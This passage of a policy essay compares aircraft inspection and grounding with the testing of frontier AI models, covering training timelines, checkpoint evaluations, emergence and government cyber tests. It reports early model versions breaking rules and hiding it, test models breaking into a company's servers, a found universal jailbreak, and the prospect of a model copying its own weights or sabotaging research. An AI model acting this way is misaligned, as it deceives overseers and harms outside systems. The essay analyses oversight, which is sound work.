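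Boeing had written a better inspection that had mechanics check whether pieces of the bearing were sticking out. It put the procedure in the maintenance manual but, according to UPS, never in the schedule of required work. ABC News reports in *UPS never required inspection of part that failed before engine flew off* (2026) that UPS never required it either. The crash came 23 years after the first known failure. Much as at Davis-Besse, the people who saw the damage did not understand what it could lead to.

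The MD-11 was grounded within days of the crash. UPS grounded its MD-11s on November 7, on Boeing's recommendation, and the FAA grounded the type the next day. On November 14 the FAA also grounded the DC-10, which has a similar design. UPS then found broken bearing rings on three of its 26 aircraft, so the grounding may have prevented another crash. The MD-11 returned to service in May 2026, and airlines must now replace the bearings every 4,000 flights, which is about two-thirds of the shortest bearing life on record. This rule doesn't depend on anyone finding a crack.

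The NTSB has not determined the probable cause. At the time of the ABC News report, the agency's final findings seemed likely to come in late 2026 or early 2027.

### When the design is wrong

A design fault doesn't grow with use. Flight control software that reacts wrongly to a faulty sensor is as dangerous on a new aircraft as on an old one, and an inspector could take the new aircraft apart without finding anything broken. Design reviews and simulator tests can reveal the fault if somebody thinks to try the right combination of events. Otherwise it may stay hidden until that combination happens in service.

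This was roughly the position with the Boeing 737 MAX:

- October 29, 2018: the first crash.
- Early December 2018: FAA analysts estimated that, without a fix, there could be about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet.
- March 10, 2019: the second crash.
- March 13, 2019: the FAA grounded the aircraft.

People on the first flight had no useful warning. For everyone who flew on the type afterward, the first crash was the warning, and it came 132 days before the second. The FAA had its estimate after about five weeks and let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. It grounded the aircraft 135 days after the first crash.

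Fifteen crashes over three or four decades would average one every two or three years, but the next one could still have happened before the software was ready. A mechanic can measure a crack and estimate how many flights are left, but a design fault of this kind can cause a crash on any flight where the wrong combination of events occurs.

### Why a fleet that grows slowly gives warning

Two features of aviation limit how many people a new design can harm before anyone notices a fault. A manufacturer first flies a few test aircraft with specialist crews and no paying passengers. Boeing tested the first version of the MAX for a little more than a year, using four aircraft. The manufacturer then has to build and deliver the aircraft one at a time.

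Test flights catch faults that show up often but usually miss rare ones. Suppose a hidden fault causes one crash in every 250,000 flights on average. A programme of 2,000 test flights has less than a 1 percent chance of revealing it, so the fault will almost certainly first appear on a flight carrying passengers.

Suppose the manufacturer delivers 20 aircraft a month and each makes 150 flights a month. The fleet completes its first 250,000 flights after about 13 months, when about 260 aircraft are in service. If a crash happens then, and the regulator takes 30 days to understand it and ground the fleet, the aircraft will make about 40,000 more flights in that time. The chance of another crash before the grounding is about 15 percent.

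If the manufacturer could instead deliver 5,000 aircraft on the first day, the fleet would complete 250,000 flights in 10 days. In the 30 days that the regulator needs, it would complete another 750,000, enough for three more crashes on average. The risk per flight and the regulator are the same in both cases, but slow delivery means that fewer flights take place while the regulator is still working out what went wrong.

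The MAX had been carrying passengers for 17 months when the first one crashed. About 250 were in service then, and nearly 400 by the time of the grounding, while customers had ordered several thousand more. The fleet's slow growth did not prevent the second crash, but if thousands had been flying from the start, there would probably have been more than two crashes over the same period.

### Which aircraft hazard does an AI model resemble?

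A newly released AI model is more like the 737 MAX than like an ageing fuselage. Its weights don't wear out, so every copy has the same faults throughout its use. Inspecting it at fixed intervals would reveal little unless the tests had improved or people had found new ways to use it.

New uses are one area where AI models are less like aircraft. An airline needs approval to make a major change to an aircraft, but a customer can often give a model new tools without asking a regulator. The hazard from a model can therefore grow after release, though in jumps and at an unknown rate.

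The bigger difference is that a hosted model can reach users worldwide on the day it comes out, because the developer does not have to build a new one for each customer. The main limit is the number of computers available to run it. Such a release resembles the hypothetical fleet of 5,000 aircraft delivered at once. A developer could imitate the slow growth of a real fleet by admitting users in stages, but the technology does not require this.

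AI has one large advantage in testing, because a developer can run many copies of a model at once and finish 250,000 trials far sooner than test pilots could make 250,000 flights. If a fault appears at random about once in 250,000 trials, and the testers would recognize it, they have a good chance of finding it before release. But unlike a rare aircraft fault, which appears by chance, a model's faults can be found by users who look for them on purpose. Once a user finds a prompt that gets around the safeguards, they can reuse it and tell others, so a failure that was rare in testing can become common within days.

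A regulator could halt a hosted model even faster than it could ground an aircraft, since the developer can cut off access without waiting for planes to land. But the regulator would still need a warning to act on. In both the MAX and the UPS cases, the regulator grounded the type only after people had died, though it could still protect those who would later have flown on it or lived under its path. Learning from a first accident depends on that accident being limited, and Stelling and colleagues doubt that every harm from AI will be limited.

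The closest counterpart to a growing crack is a dangerous ability that may develop over weeks of training, before a model is released. Testers could in principle catch it partway, as mechanics catch cracks. But aircraft engineers know roughly how fast a crack grows, partly because a test airframe in a rig has already undergone more wear than any aircraft in service. A company training the most capable model yet has no more capable model to learn from.

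## How long does an AI model take to make, and when could anyone inspect it?

A leading AI model probably reaches its first outside users well under a year after pretraining starts. An airliner can fly for longer than that between two inspections of the same part. The developer can test the model at any point in its development, but outsiders can test it only when the developer lets them.

### How long training takes

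The research behind a model can take longer than the training. Greg Brockman of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, said that a base model from around March 2026 brought together two years of research, according to a forum comment by gw (*gw's Shortform*, 2026). (A base model has gone through pretraining but not yet reinforcement learning.) gw adds that outsiders usually estimate that the largest training runs take three to four months. gw also infers that OpenAI's next base model followed five to six months later, though this depends on a guess about which model is which.

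Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks trends in AI, estimates from 38 models that the length of leading training runs has grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020, doubling roughly every two years. Longer runs would give a regulator more time to notice a problem. But Epoch AI also calculates that runs longer than about nine months do not make economic sense, and it expects leading runs to reach that limit around 2027.

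The limit exists because a run is largely stuck with the chips and methods it started with. Suppose a developer has fixed its release date and has to choose when to begin training. An earlier start gives more days of training, while a later start gives better chips and methods. On Epoch AI's estimates, better methods get three times as much out of the same computation each year, and a dollar buys 1.35 times as much computing power. Together they raise the value of a day's training at a rate, g, of ln 3 + ln 1.35 ≈ 1.4 a year. A run of L years then achieves an amount proportional to

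L × e^(−gL)

which is largest when L = 1/g, or about 0.71 years. That is 8.6 months, Epoch AI's central estimate, with a 90 percent range of about 6 to 14 months.

A developer in a hurry loses fairly little by training for less than the ideal time. By the same formula, a four-month run achieves about 80 percent as much as an ideal one. Faster progress also shortens the ideal run. If methods improved sixfold each year, the top of Epoch AI's range, it would last under six months. So if AI speeds up the search for better methods, training runs could get shorter as the models become more dangerous.

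The number of days is also a poor guide to how much a model changes in that time. Epoch AI notes that developers can, with some engineering, add new chips in the middle of a run. The second half might then involve several times as much computation as the first, so monthly tests that were frequent enough at the start could be too far apart by the end.

RL is harder to date, partly because it can continue after a developer's staff have started using the model.

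### A calendar for Claude Mythos Preview

Public documentation of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview is fairly good for a 2026 model. Many of the dates come from its system card, a developer's report on a new model's abilities and safety tests. The date of the first outside test comes from The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*. METR is a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities.

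| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Before February 24 | Early signs in training suggest very strong general abilities |
| Just before February 24 | Anthropic reviews an early version for 24 hours |
| February 24 | Anthropic opens the early version to internal use |
| March | METR tests an early version during a limited period |
| April 7 | Anthropic releases a later version to selected organizations |
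| June 9 | Anthropic releases a successor, Claude Mythos 5 |

Six weeks passed between the model's first internal use and its release. METR tested the model between one week and just over five weeks before the release. It estimated that the model could complete tasks that take a person at least 16 hours about half the time. The margin of error was wide, from 8.5 to 55 hours, because the model was near the limit of what METR's tests could measure.

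The 24-hour review was new. With earlier models, Anthropic had let staff use a new version as soon as tests during training looked good enough. This time it withheld tools that would let the model act on the company's systems while a team ran about a dozen checks in parallel. In one, the team replayed a week of real requests from Anthropic's programmers and monitored what the model did. The team found no evidence of coherent harmful goals and recommended going ahead.

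The review missed the most worrying behaviour, which appeared only once staff were using the model under monitoring. Anthropic's automated tester was bad at imitating very long working sessions, and a small group of testers could not use the model in as many ways as the whole staff. Some of the behaviour was also very rare. Early versions broke a rule and then tried to hide it in fewer than 1 in 100,000 interactions. A test of a few thousand interactions would usually find none of these cases, much as test flights usually miss rare faults.

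Public reporting was further behind. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report covered Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models, as METR noted in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. It did not cover a considerably stronger model that Anthropic's staff had from February 24 and, according to the company's later risk assessment, used heavily for coding and generating data.

Mythos Preview never went on general release. OpenAI gave selected organizations access to GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026, but planned to open it to paying ChatGPT customers within days, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

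### What a developer can see during training

During pretraining, developers continuously record a number called the *loss*. At each point in a text, the model gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). The loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. If p is always one-half, the loss is 0.69, and if p is always one-quarter, it is 1.39. A related measure, *perplexity*, is e raised to the power of the loss. In these two cases it is 2 and 4, the number of equally likely tokens that would give the same loss.

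Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss is useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining. He was responding to *Perplexity and Intelligence*, in which OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), published his company's record and proposed the measure as a common yardstick for AI developers.

The pace of improvement can also change abruptly from one model to the next, as it did at OpenAI. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, calculate that the loss of OpenAI's models has fallen about seven times faster since February 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. Three months at the new rate bring as much improvement as 21 months at the old one. The causes may be ordinary; gw thinks OpenAI fixed problems that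 had held back its pretraining and then applied two years of research at once. But whatever the cause, a regulator that had scheduled inspections according to the old rate would have spaced them too far apart.

Nobody can tell from a falling loss which abilities have improved, because the loss is an average over all kinds of text. Suppose one token in 100,000 comes from text about breaking into computers, and the model doubles the probability it assigns to the correct token in that text. The loss would fall by ln 2/100,000, or about 0.000007, which nobody would notice.

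The loss from pretraining also doesn't reflect what a model learns in RL. Lorica (2026) reports in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, had about the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 for general ability, and attributes much of the gain to RL. The scores appear to be on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests. Epoch AI finds that the record on this index has risen by about 14 points a year since reasoning models arrived in September 2024. At that rate, the 22-point gap between the two models equals about a year and a half of progress.

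During RL, developers can watch the model's scores on the tasks it is practising. Microsoft AI (2026) reports that the science and coding scores of its MAI-Thinking-1 model rose log-linearly over many thousands of training steps. This means that each doubling of the number of steps adds about the same amount, so the model gains about as much between steps 1,000 and 2,000 as between steps 4,000 and 8,000. Tests at equal intervals would therefore be too sparse early in the run and more frequent than necessary later. If dangerous abilities followed the same curve, those that appeared later in the run would give more warning. But Microsoft's curve is for science and coding, and a developer can speed up progress again by adding computing power or changing the tasks.

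Someone has to test a checkpoint to learn whether a model can do something dangerous. Automated tests are quick enough to run on several checkpoints, as Anthropic did when it tested Mythos Preview for biological and chemical dangers. Trials with people take longer. In one, biologists with PhDs had up to three days to write a laboratory protocol with the model's help, and experts then had to grade the results. Because such trials are slow, Anthropic ran them on an earlier checkpoint and used the automated tests to judge that the released version was about as capable.

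### A checkpoint that went out of date

Testing an earlier version is a shortcut that does not always work. Before the release of Mythos Preview, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tested an early checkpoint of the model on two simulated computer networks. The exercise on one network was a 32-step attack that would take a person about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the checkpoint completed this attack in 3 of 10 attempts and never completed the exercise on the second network.

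After publishing those results, AISI received a newer checkpoint, which completed the first exercise in 6 of 10 attempts and the second in 3 of 10, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. With so few attempts, the improvement on the first exercise could be luck. But Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), which combines about 15 tests, also finds the later checkpoint much stronger at exploiting software flaws. The earlier checkpoint was close to OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which was two or three months ahead of the trend, while the later one was about seven months ahead.

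The newer version was the one Anthropic had released on April 7. So the British government's testers had measured a weaker model before the release, and they measured the released version when other organizations already had it. The two versions were probably no more than six weeks apart. If an alert threshold had fallen between their capability levels, the last test before release would have found the model below it.

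Testers can also underestimate what a model can do without further training. Models do better when they can use more computation, which testers measure in tokens, to reason and try different approaches. To compare models over time, AISI allows 2.5 million tokens for each of its shorter hacking tasks. It allows up to 100 million for the simulated networks and expects that the newest models would do even better with more. A customer or thief who let a model use more tokens could therefore get more out of it than its testers did.

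### Testing time has shrunk

*Lab Behavior & Industry*, an overview that draws partly on *Financial Times* reporting, says OpenAI evaluated GPT-4 for six months or more before releasing it in March 2023. The evaluation of o3, in 2025, took less than a week. The decline has not been steady, since METR, an outside tester, received GPT-5 four weeks before its release in August 2025. These figures are not strictly comparable, because the GPT-4 figure covers OpenAI's own work and the GPT-5 figure covers a single outside tester.

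Some outside testers told Axios for *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* that by July 2026 they were getting days to test a model instead of the weeks they once had. They often have to share one connection to the model with other testers and soon reach its usage limit, so they cannot fully use even those days.

Tests for AI models are getting harder to build. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios that a client wanted a test in which models attack serious, unpublished software flaws. He said that to build it responsibly, he would have to buy information about such flaws for $50,000 to $100,000 each, bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments.

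Competition probably explains part of why testing time is so short. GPT-4 stayed at the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index for about a year, and no model since has led for much more than three months, according to Epoch AI. A month of testing would have taken about a twelfth of GPT-4's lead, but it would take about a third of a three-month lead. Outside testers are also in a weak position to ask for more time, former METR researcher Lawrence Chan told Axios, because companies give them access to unreleased models voluntarily and testers have to stay on good terms with them.

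People familiar with OpenAI's training told Reuters that the company often runs several evaluations at once, which produce so much data that even its own employees sometimes struggle to follow it, according to The Decoder.

A shorter period of access does not reduce E, the time a proper assessment takes. If the assessment needs four weeks and the developer allows one, a regulator that cannot delay the release has to decide on incomplete results or let the release go ahead before the assessment is finished.

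### Harm can begin before release

Some testers think that release is the wrong moment to inspect in any case. Testing just before release suits products that mainly endanger their buyers, such as cars, toys and medical devices, METR argues. A powerful AI model can endanger the public while only its developer has it:

- Thieves could steal the weights.
- An employee could secretly misuse the model.
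- The model could pursue aims that nobody intended, for instance by sabotaging research or copying its own weights to outside computers. This could happen during internal use or even during training.

METR compares this with nuclear technology and research on dangerous pathogens, where strict security begins long before deployment. It wants developers to forecast a model's abilities before training it, and to test for dangerous abilities before widespread internal use at the latest.

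The type of danger also determines what a halt can achieve. Stopping internal use ends the risk from that use, but METR points out that stopping a training run does not end the risk of theft, because the weights already exist. A regulator that halted a run after the model had become dangerous would still have to make sure the developer guarded or deleted the weights.

"External deployment is just no longer the important barrier for harm," Marius Hobbhahn, chief executive of the testing organization Apollo Research, wrote in July 2026, because a capable model with bad aims would already do damage during training or internal tests. Days earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that models it was testing had broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* attributes the break-in mainly to a research prototype that OpenAI never meant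 to release. CyberScoop reports that only a few OpenAI employees used the prototype. According to a timeline by Willison (2026), OpenAI had begun training an experimental model, apparently this one, on May 7, about two months earlier.

A regulator that inspected models only at release would never have seen this model. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Meta later said their models had also hacked real systems in testing before release.

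OpenAI has since moved some of its checks earlier. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra had to pass behavioural tests before internal use, and its use was then restricted for a period before more staff could use it to write code. The company also encrypts Astra's checkpoints and monitors its activity with a system that alerts people who can stop it.

Hobbhahn's claim is still stronger than the evidence for it. The break-ins show that harm can begin before release. But unless somebody steals the model, a criminal who wants its help usually has to wait until the developer offers it to customers. Release also expands the group of people who might misuse it from the company's staff to potentially anyone.

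### Why the finished model needs a test too

METR itself says that testing before release is probably necessary, though not sufficient. One reason it is needed is that safeguards against misuse are part of the finished product. In June 2026, Anthropic released one new model in two configurations, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, with different safeguards (Anthropic, 2026). Testing the weights alone could not show how safe either configuration would be once customers could use it.

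Safeguards can also change at the last moment. AISI's experts took six hours to find a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, a way of prompting the model that gets around its safeguards in general. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but AISI could not properly test the final configuration before the launch, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals*. The public therefore had to rely on OpenAI and testers it had hired for assurance that the fix worked.

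An early test can make a model look less safe, as well as less capable, than it will be when finished. Nearly all the serious incidents that Anthropic recorded with Mythos Preview involved early versions. The company changed the training in response and found the final version much better behaved. A regulator that had tested only in February would have thought the model more reckless and less skilled at hacking than the final version was.

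A final test is therefore still needed even if inspectors test the model earlier. It can begin only when the developer has stopped changing both the model and its safeguards, so it has to fit into the days just before release, when testers say they are already short of time.

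## Do dangerous capabilities arrive suddenly?

Testing checkpoints gives a regulator useful warning only if a dangerous ability takes longer to develop than the regulator takes to respond. Many people say that AI abilities appear suddenly, but they may mean quite different things:

- An ability can appear abruptly during a training run, between one checkpoint and the next.
- A new model can be far more capable than the one before it, even if its abilities grew steadily during training.
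- A test score can leap while the skill behind it grows smoothly.

Even weekly tests might not give enough warning if a capability appeared abruptly during training. A large difference between successive models would surprise a regulator who judged the next model by the last one, but testing checkpoints during training could still reveal it in time. A sudden jump in a test score may only mean that the test was too crude to detect gradual improvement.

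### The dispute over emergence

The academic debate grew quickly after Jason Wei and colleagues published *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022). They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. On a test of simple arithmetic, for example, versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 scored close to zero until they reached 13 billion weights, and then did much better.

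Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the scoring method often creates the jump. If a model must get every digit of a sum right to earn any credit, its score stays near zero even as it gets better at individual digits. When they gave partial credit for the same answers, scores rose smoothly. On one large collection of tests, more than 92 percent of the apparent jumps came from two all-or-nothing scoring methods. They also made image-recognition models appear to jump by scoring them more strictly.

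Wei and colleagues had already published some evidence for the same conclusion. Hillebrandt (2023) reproduces the captions of their charts in *When training AI, we should escalate the frequency of capability tests*. The charts show the loss alongside the error rate on tasks such as unscrambling words. The loss was falling at model sizes where the error rate had hardly moved.

Schaeffer and colleagues did not show that every ability grows smoothly. Partial credit also isn't always the right measure, because some tasks and some kinds of harm are all-or-nothing. For example, someone who needs a correct sum has no use for an answer with four of its five digits right.

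### An attack with twenty steps

If a cyberattack has 20 steps that must all succeed, and a model succeeds at each one independently with probability p, the model completes the attack with probability p²⁰.

| Success rate at each step | Chance of completing the attack |
|---|---|
| 80% | about 1% |
| 90% | about 12% |
| 95% | about 36% |
| 99% | about 82% |

From the top row to the bottom, the model becomes less than a quarter more likely to succeed at each step of the attack, but about 70 times more likely to complete it. If an unfinished attack does no damage, the danger depends on the chance of completion in the right-hand column, even if the success rate per step in the left-hand column has grown smoothly.

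A regulator who tests only whole attacks also measures only what the right-hand column shows. If the model succeeds at each of the 20 steps 80 percent of the time, ten attempts at the whole attack have about an 11 percent chance of producing even one success, so the model will usually look harmless. If the testers instead have the model try each step ten times, they get 200 results, enough to estimate the success rate per step to within about 6 percentage points.

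Measuring a model's success rate on each step of an attack can add months of warning. Suppose an attack has 20 steps, the model's error rate per step halves every four months, and the danger threshold is a 50 percent chance of completing the attack, which requires about 96.6 percent success per step. A regulator who raises the alarm at 80 percent success per step has about ten months before the model reaches the threshold. One who waits until the model completes 12 percent of its attacks has about six.

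Repeated attempts can reduce this margin. At 80 percent per step, an attacker who can keep trying after failures has about an even chance of succeeding at least once in 60 attempts. A bigger problem is a model that learns to notice when a step has failed and try it again. One retry per step raises the success rate for each step from 80 percent to 96 percent, and the chance of completing the attack from 1 percent to 44 percent. The model is no better at any single attempt, so a test of isolated steps would miss this real increase in danger.

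More computation can have a similar effect. AISI found that raising the computation limits in tests also changes how fast the leading models seem to be improving.

AISI tested Claude Mythos Preview on a simulated company network and reports that the early checkpoint completed an average of 22 steps in a 32-step attack. That was a moderate improvement on Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model, which averaged 16. But Mythos Preview finished the attack in 3 of its 10 attempts, and no earlier model had finished it.

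The three complete attempts account for 96 of roughly 220 steps, so the other seven averaged only about 18. Most attempts ended not far beyond the average for Opus 4.6, while the few that got past the difficult part finished. This suggests that a few hard steps held the models back, unlike in the example above, where all steps are equally hard. Testers who measure steps have to identify the hard ones, and an attacker may find a route that avoids them.

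### Predicting abilities before training

A regulator would have even more time if developers could predict a model's abilities before training it. Small training runs already give a good forecast of a large model's loss, a measure of its prediction error, because loss falls regularly as computing power grows. OpenAI made this kind of predictability a major aim of its work on GPT-4.

Scores on particular tasks are harder to predict, and researchers have not settled on a method. Those who tried to predict scores directly from a model's size, data or computing power often found a noisy relationship. Many now predict the loss first and then the score from the loss. This tends to be more stable, but any error in the first prediction carries over into the second. In 2025 results on models of up to 17 billion weights, however, predicting accuracy directly from computing power worked better than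 the two-step method.

A model's score on a multiple-choice test can be unpredictable even when its loss is predictable. Suppose a model gives the right answer a probability of 30 percent and the three wrong answers 35, 20 and 15 percent. It picks the 35 percent answer and gets the question wrong. A larger model gives the right answer 36 percent. If the wrong answer that the smaller model picked has fallen to 29 percent, the larger model gets the question right, but if that answer has risen to 40 percent, the larger model still gets it wrong. To predict the score, a researcher has to predict the probabilities of the wrong answers too.

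Some test scores also become predictable only after a model's loss falls below a certain level, which may be late for a warning. Averages over dozens of tests follow smoother trends, but a regulator worried about one dangerous ability cannot rely on an average.

Hillebrandt suggested that a developer with a new training method first use it with much less computing power than the leading models took, then pause to test how capable the resulting model is. If the small model is already better than the leading ones, a full-sized run would produce a large jump in capability, and the developer can stop.

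This would catch some jumps but miss a kind that Davidson (2026) describes in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* Many improvements in training methods do little on small runs, or even make them worse, and help only on large ones. In his invented example, a new design makes training 1.1 times as efficient in a run of 10²⁰ calculations and 4 times as efficient in a run of 10²⁵. A developer who tried it only on the small run would expect almost no gain on the large one.

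### Forecasting a jump during training

Changes inside a model may provide warning of a new ability even when its test scores do not. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (Howe, 2026) tested this idea on very small transformers, the type of model behind today's chatbots. The ability was *induction*, which means noticing that a sequence has begun to repeat and predicting that it will continue as before. For example, a model that has seen "A B" predicts "B" when "A" appears again. Induction first requires a component that looks back at the previous token, so Howe used the appearance of that component as a warning sign.

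Howe trained 30 copies of the same design on an invented language, varying only the random starting point. Induction appeared abruptly in every copy, between training steps 5,650 and 7,400. The alarm came a median of 975 steps earlier, or about 15 percent of the run. The loss was just as good for ranking which copies would learn induction first, but it gave only 50 steps' warning.

Howe used half the copies to work out a 300-step window after the alarm in which the ability should appear. The ability appeared inside that window in all 15 of the other copies. Howe then published the rule before training any more models, so that nobody could adjust it to fit the results. The rule held for all 10 models with a wider design and less repetitive text, and for 9 of 10 trained on a different invented language.

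To test for false alarms, Howe also trained 15 models that could not learn induction, either because their text never repeated or because they had only one layer. None of them set off the alarm. But when Howe invented a language in which looking back at the previous token was useful for a reason other than induction, the alarm went off in all 10 models that could not learn induction. Howe got rid of these false alarms by also requiring the model to show slight signs of the copying behaviour itself.

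The fixed gap of 975 steps was also unreliable. It became 2.27 times as long when Howe halved the learning rate, which controls how much the model changes at each step. The alarm's timing was steadier as a proportion, coming about 84 percent of the way to the ability's appearance across 80 models. A rule based on this proportion was right for all five new models.

If that proportion held in a large training run with a constant pace and the alarm sounded on day 50, the model would gain the ability around day 60, or between day 56 and day 68 by Howe's range. Ten days is enough time for the developer to pause the run, but not for a four-week outside assessment unless the developer pauses first.

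Howe says that the alarm's use on frontier models, the most capable ones, is "not established". Researchers know how induction develops, but not what comes before most of the abilities that worry them. A developer trains its largest model once, so it doesn't have 30 copies for setting the alarm or a set of deliberately limited models for checking it. The alarm may also stop working when the training method changes. Earlier in the work, the monitor that best controlled false alarms did worst after such a change.

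So an ability can appear suddenly and still be preceded by warning signs, at least in models small enough to train on a single gaming graphics card. This does not resolve Barnett and Thiergart's doubt that anyone knows the right precursor for a dangerous ability or how far ahead it will appear.

### Was Claude Mythos Preview a leap?

Most of the evidence on jumps between leading models concerns hacking, because testers can measure it fairly safely on simulated networks. Epoch AI fitted a straight line to results since early 2025 on an index of hacking tests, and found that the released version of Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of that trend. The estimate is rough, with a 90 percent interval of 3 to 13 months. For OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the interval is 1 to 5 months ahead.

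Seven months is long compared with the time it takes to make a model. If a regulator had set an alert threshold six months of normal progress below the danger threshold, a single new model could have crossed both. The regulator would have had a warning only from tests of that model's checkpoints.

The jump was clearest in writing *exploits*, the code an attacker uses to take advantage of a software flaw once they have found it. Earlier models could rarely write an exploit that let the attacker run any code they liked, while Mythos Preview often could.

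Epoch AI is much less sure that Mythos Preview was a big advance in finding flaws. Across 21 organizations, recorded serious flaws were 142 percent above the 2025 level in April and 262 percent above it in May. But Anthropic was giving selected organizations up to $100 million in credits to search their software, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with that much effort. In curl, a heavily checked software library, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

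Some practitioners had seen Mythos's cyber capabilities coming. In Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic's Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026), one researcher with early access said people had been able to use AI to find more bugs than they could deal with "for months if not years". If models were already good at finding flaws but bad at exploiting them, better exploitation alone could make complete attacks much more likely. Wiblin, in *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*, gives even odds that people overstated the model's abilities, but he notes that straight-line progress on a graph can still bring huge jumps in practical impact.

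The trend that Mythos Preview exceeded was itself unreliable. AISI measures hacking tasks by how long they take a human expert, and estimates the length of task that models can complete by themselves. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations* reports that AISI changed the figure to 4.7 months in February 2026, and that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded even this faster trend. AISI could not tell whether their results reflected a new trend that was faster still or a one-time jump.

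Such revisions matter to a regulator as much as the jump does. If a danger threshold is three doublings away, the regulator has two years at 8 months per doubling but 14 months at 4.7 months per doubling. A regulator that made plans in November 2025 would have learned three months later that it had almost ten months less lead time than it had thought.

A developer can give a model hacking ability without aiming to. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that AISI thinks this ability increasingly comes as a by-product of general progress in programming and in working independently. A regulator therefore could not tell from a company's stated goals which dangerous abilities its next model will have.

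### Zero Energy

AISI responded to these results by building harder tests. It spent five months designing, building and securing a simulated company network called Zero Energy, with advice from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. AISI's earlier networks each had a weak route deliberately left for the model to find. Zero Energy had none, and its security was much stronger.

*GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, which AISI published on December 1, 2026, reports a jump from no successes to success in every finished attempt. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, failed every attempt. GPT-6 Astra, which went to its first outside users in September, broke into the network in all 11 attempts that it finished, and GPT-6.2 Astra did so in all 12. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer" (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2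 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours*).

The models also formed theories about the network, ran experiments and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen models do on its networks before.

Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) lists the limits of the test. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking, and no human defenders were watching the network. A setup error also gave the models more initial access than intended, roughly as if an attacker had already gained a foothold. AISI accepts that Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different instructions. The gap between Sol and Astra may therefore be smaller than it looks, since a count of successes doesn't measure how close Sol came to succeeding.

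Tests with a wider range of difficulty measure the gap better. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares the same two models on several sets of hacking problems. On complete attack scenarios, the average success rate rose from 27 to 59 percent. On tasks involving real software and hardware, it rose from 14 to 63 percent for easy tasks and from 17 to 39 percent for hard ones. Neither model solved any of the hardest tasks in that set.

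These are large gains, but Sol was already solving some of the problems. If each scenario had ten equally difficult steps, the success rate per step would only have to rise from about 88 to 95 percent for the overall rate to rise from 27 to 59 percent. AISI's result is what one would expect if steady but rapid progress had passed the level of difficulty AISI happened to choose for its test.

Once a model always passes a test, its success rate can't show further progress, but its time and cost still can. Constantin reports that GPT-6 Astra typically needed 42.6 hours and $429 to get through Zero Energy, while GPT-6.2 Astra needed 15.4 hours and $168. A regulator that looked only at the success rate would have judged the two models equally capable, although the newer one was nearly three times as fast.

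AI models now outgrow tests in less time than the tests take to build. For example, LAB-Bench, a set of biology tests, was released in July 2024. By September, OpenAI's o1-preview was scoring 75 percent at correcting errors in laboratory instructions, close to the 79 percent that human experts managed, according to Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break*. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR (2026), gives a similar warning about measuring AI research skills.

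Astra's abilities did not surprise OpenAI at release, however. In early August the company announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached "Critical", the top level for hacking in its safety policy. OpenAI says one way a model can reach that level is by planning and carrying out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that the company delayed the release. Selected organizations got access on September 3. So OpenAI's own tests gave about four weeks' notice of a model that later beat a test AISI had expected to last, whereas Sol's results alone would have given none.

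AISI had much less time with the next model. It tested GPT-6.2 Astra from November 10 to 13, and OpenAI published the model's system card on November 17. A regulator with the same schedule would have had four days to interpret the results, decide whether to halt the model and carry out that decision.

### What the faster fall in loss means

OpenAI's pretraining loss has been falling faster, which might be a sign of more jumps to come. Cotra and colleagues used the loss of 13 OpenAI models on a fixed set of text from the company's own code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterward.

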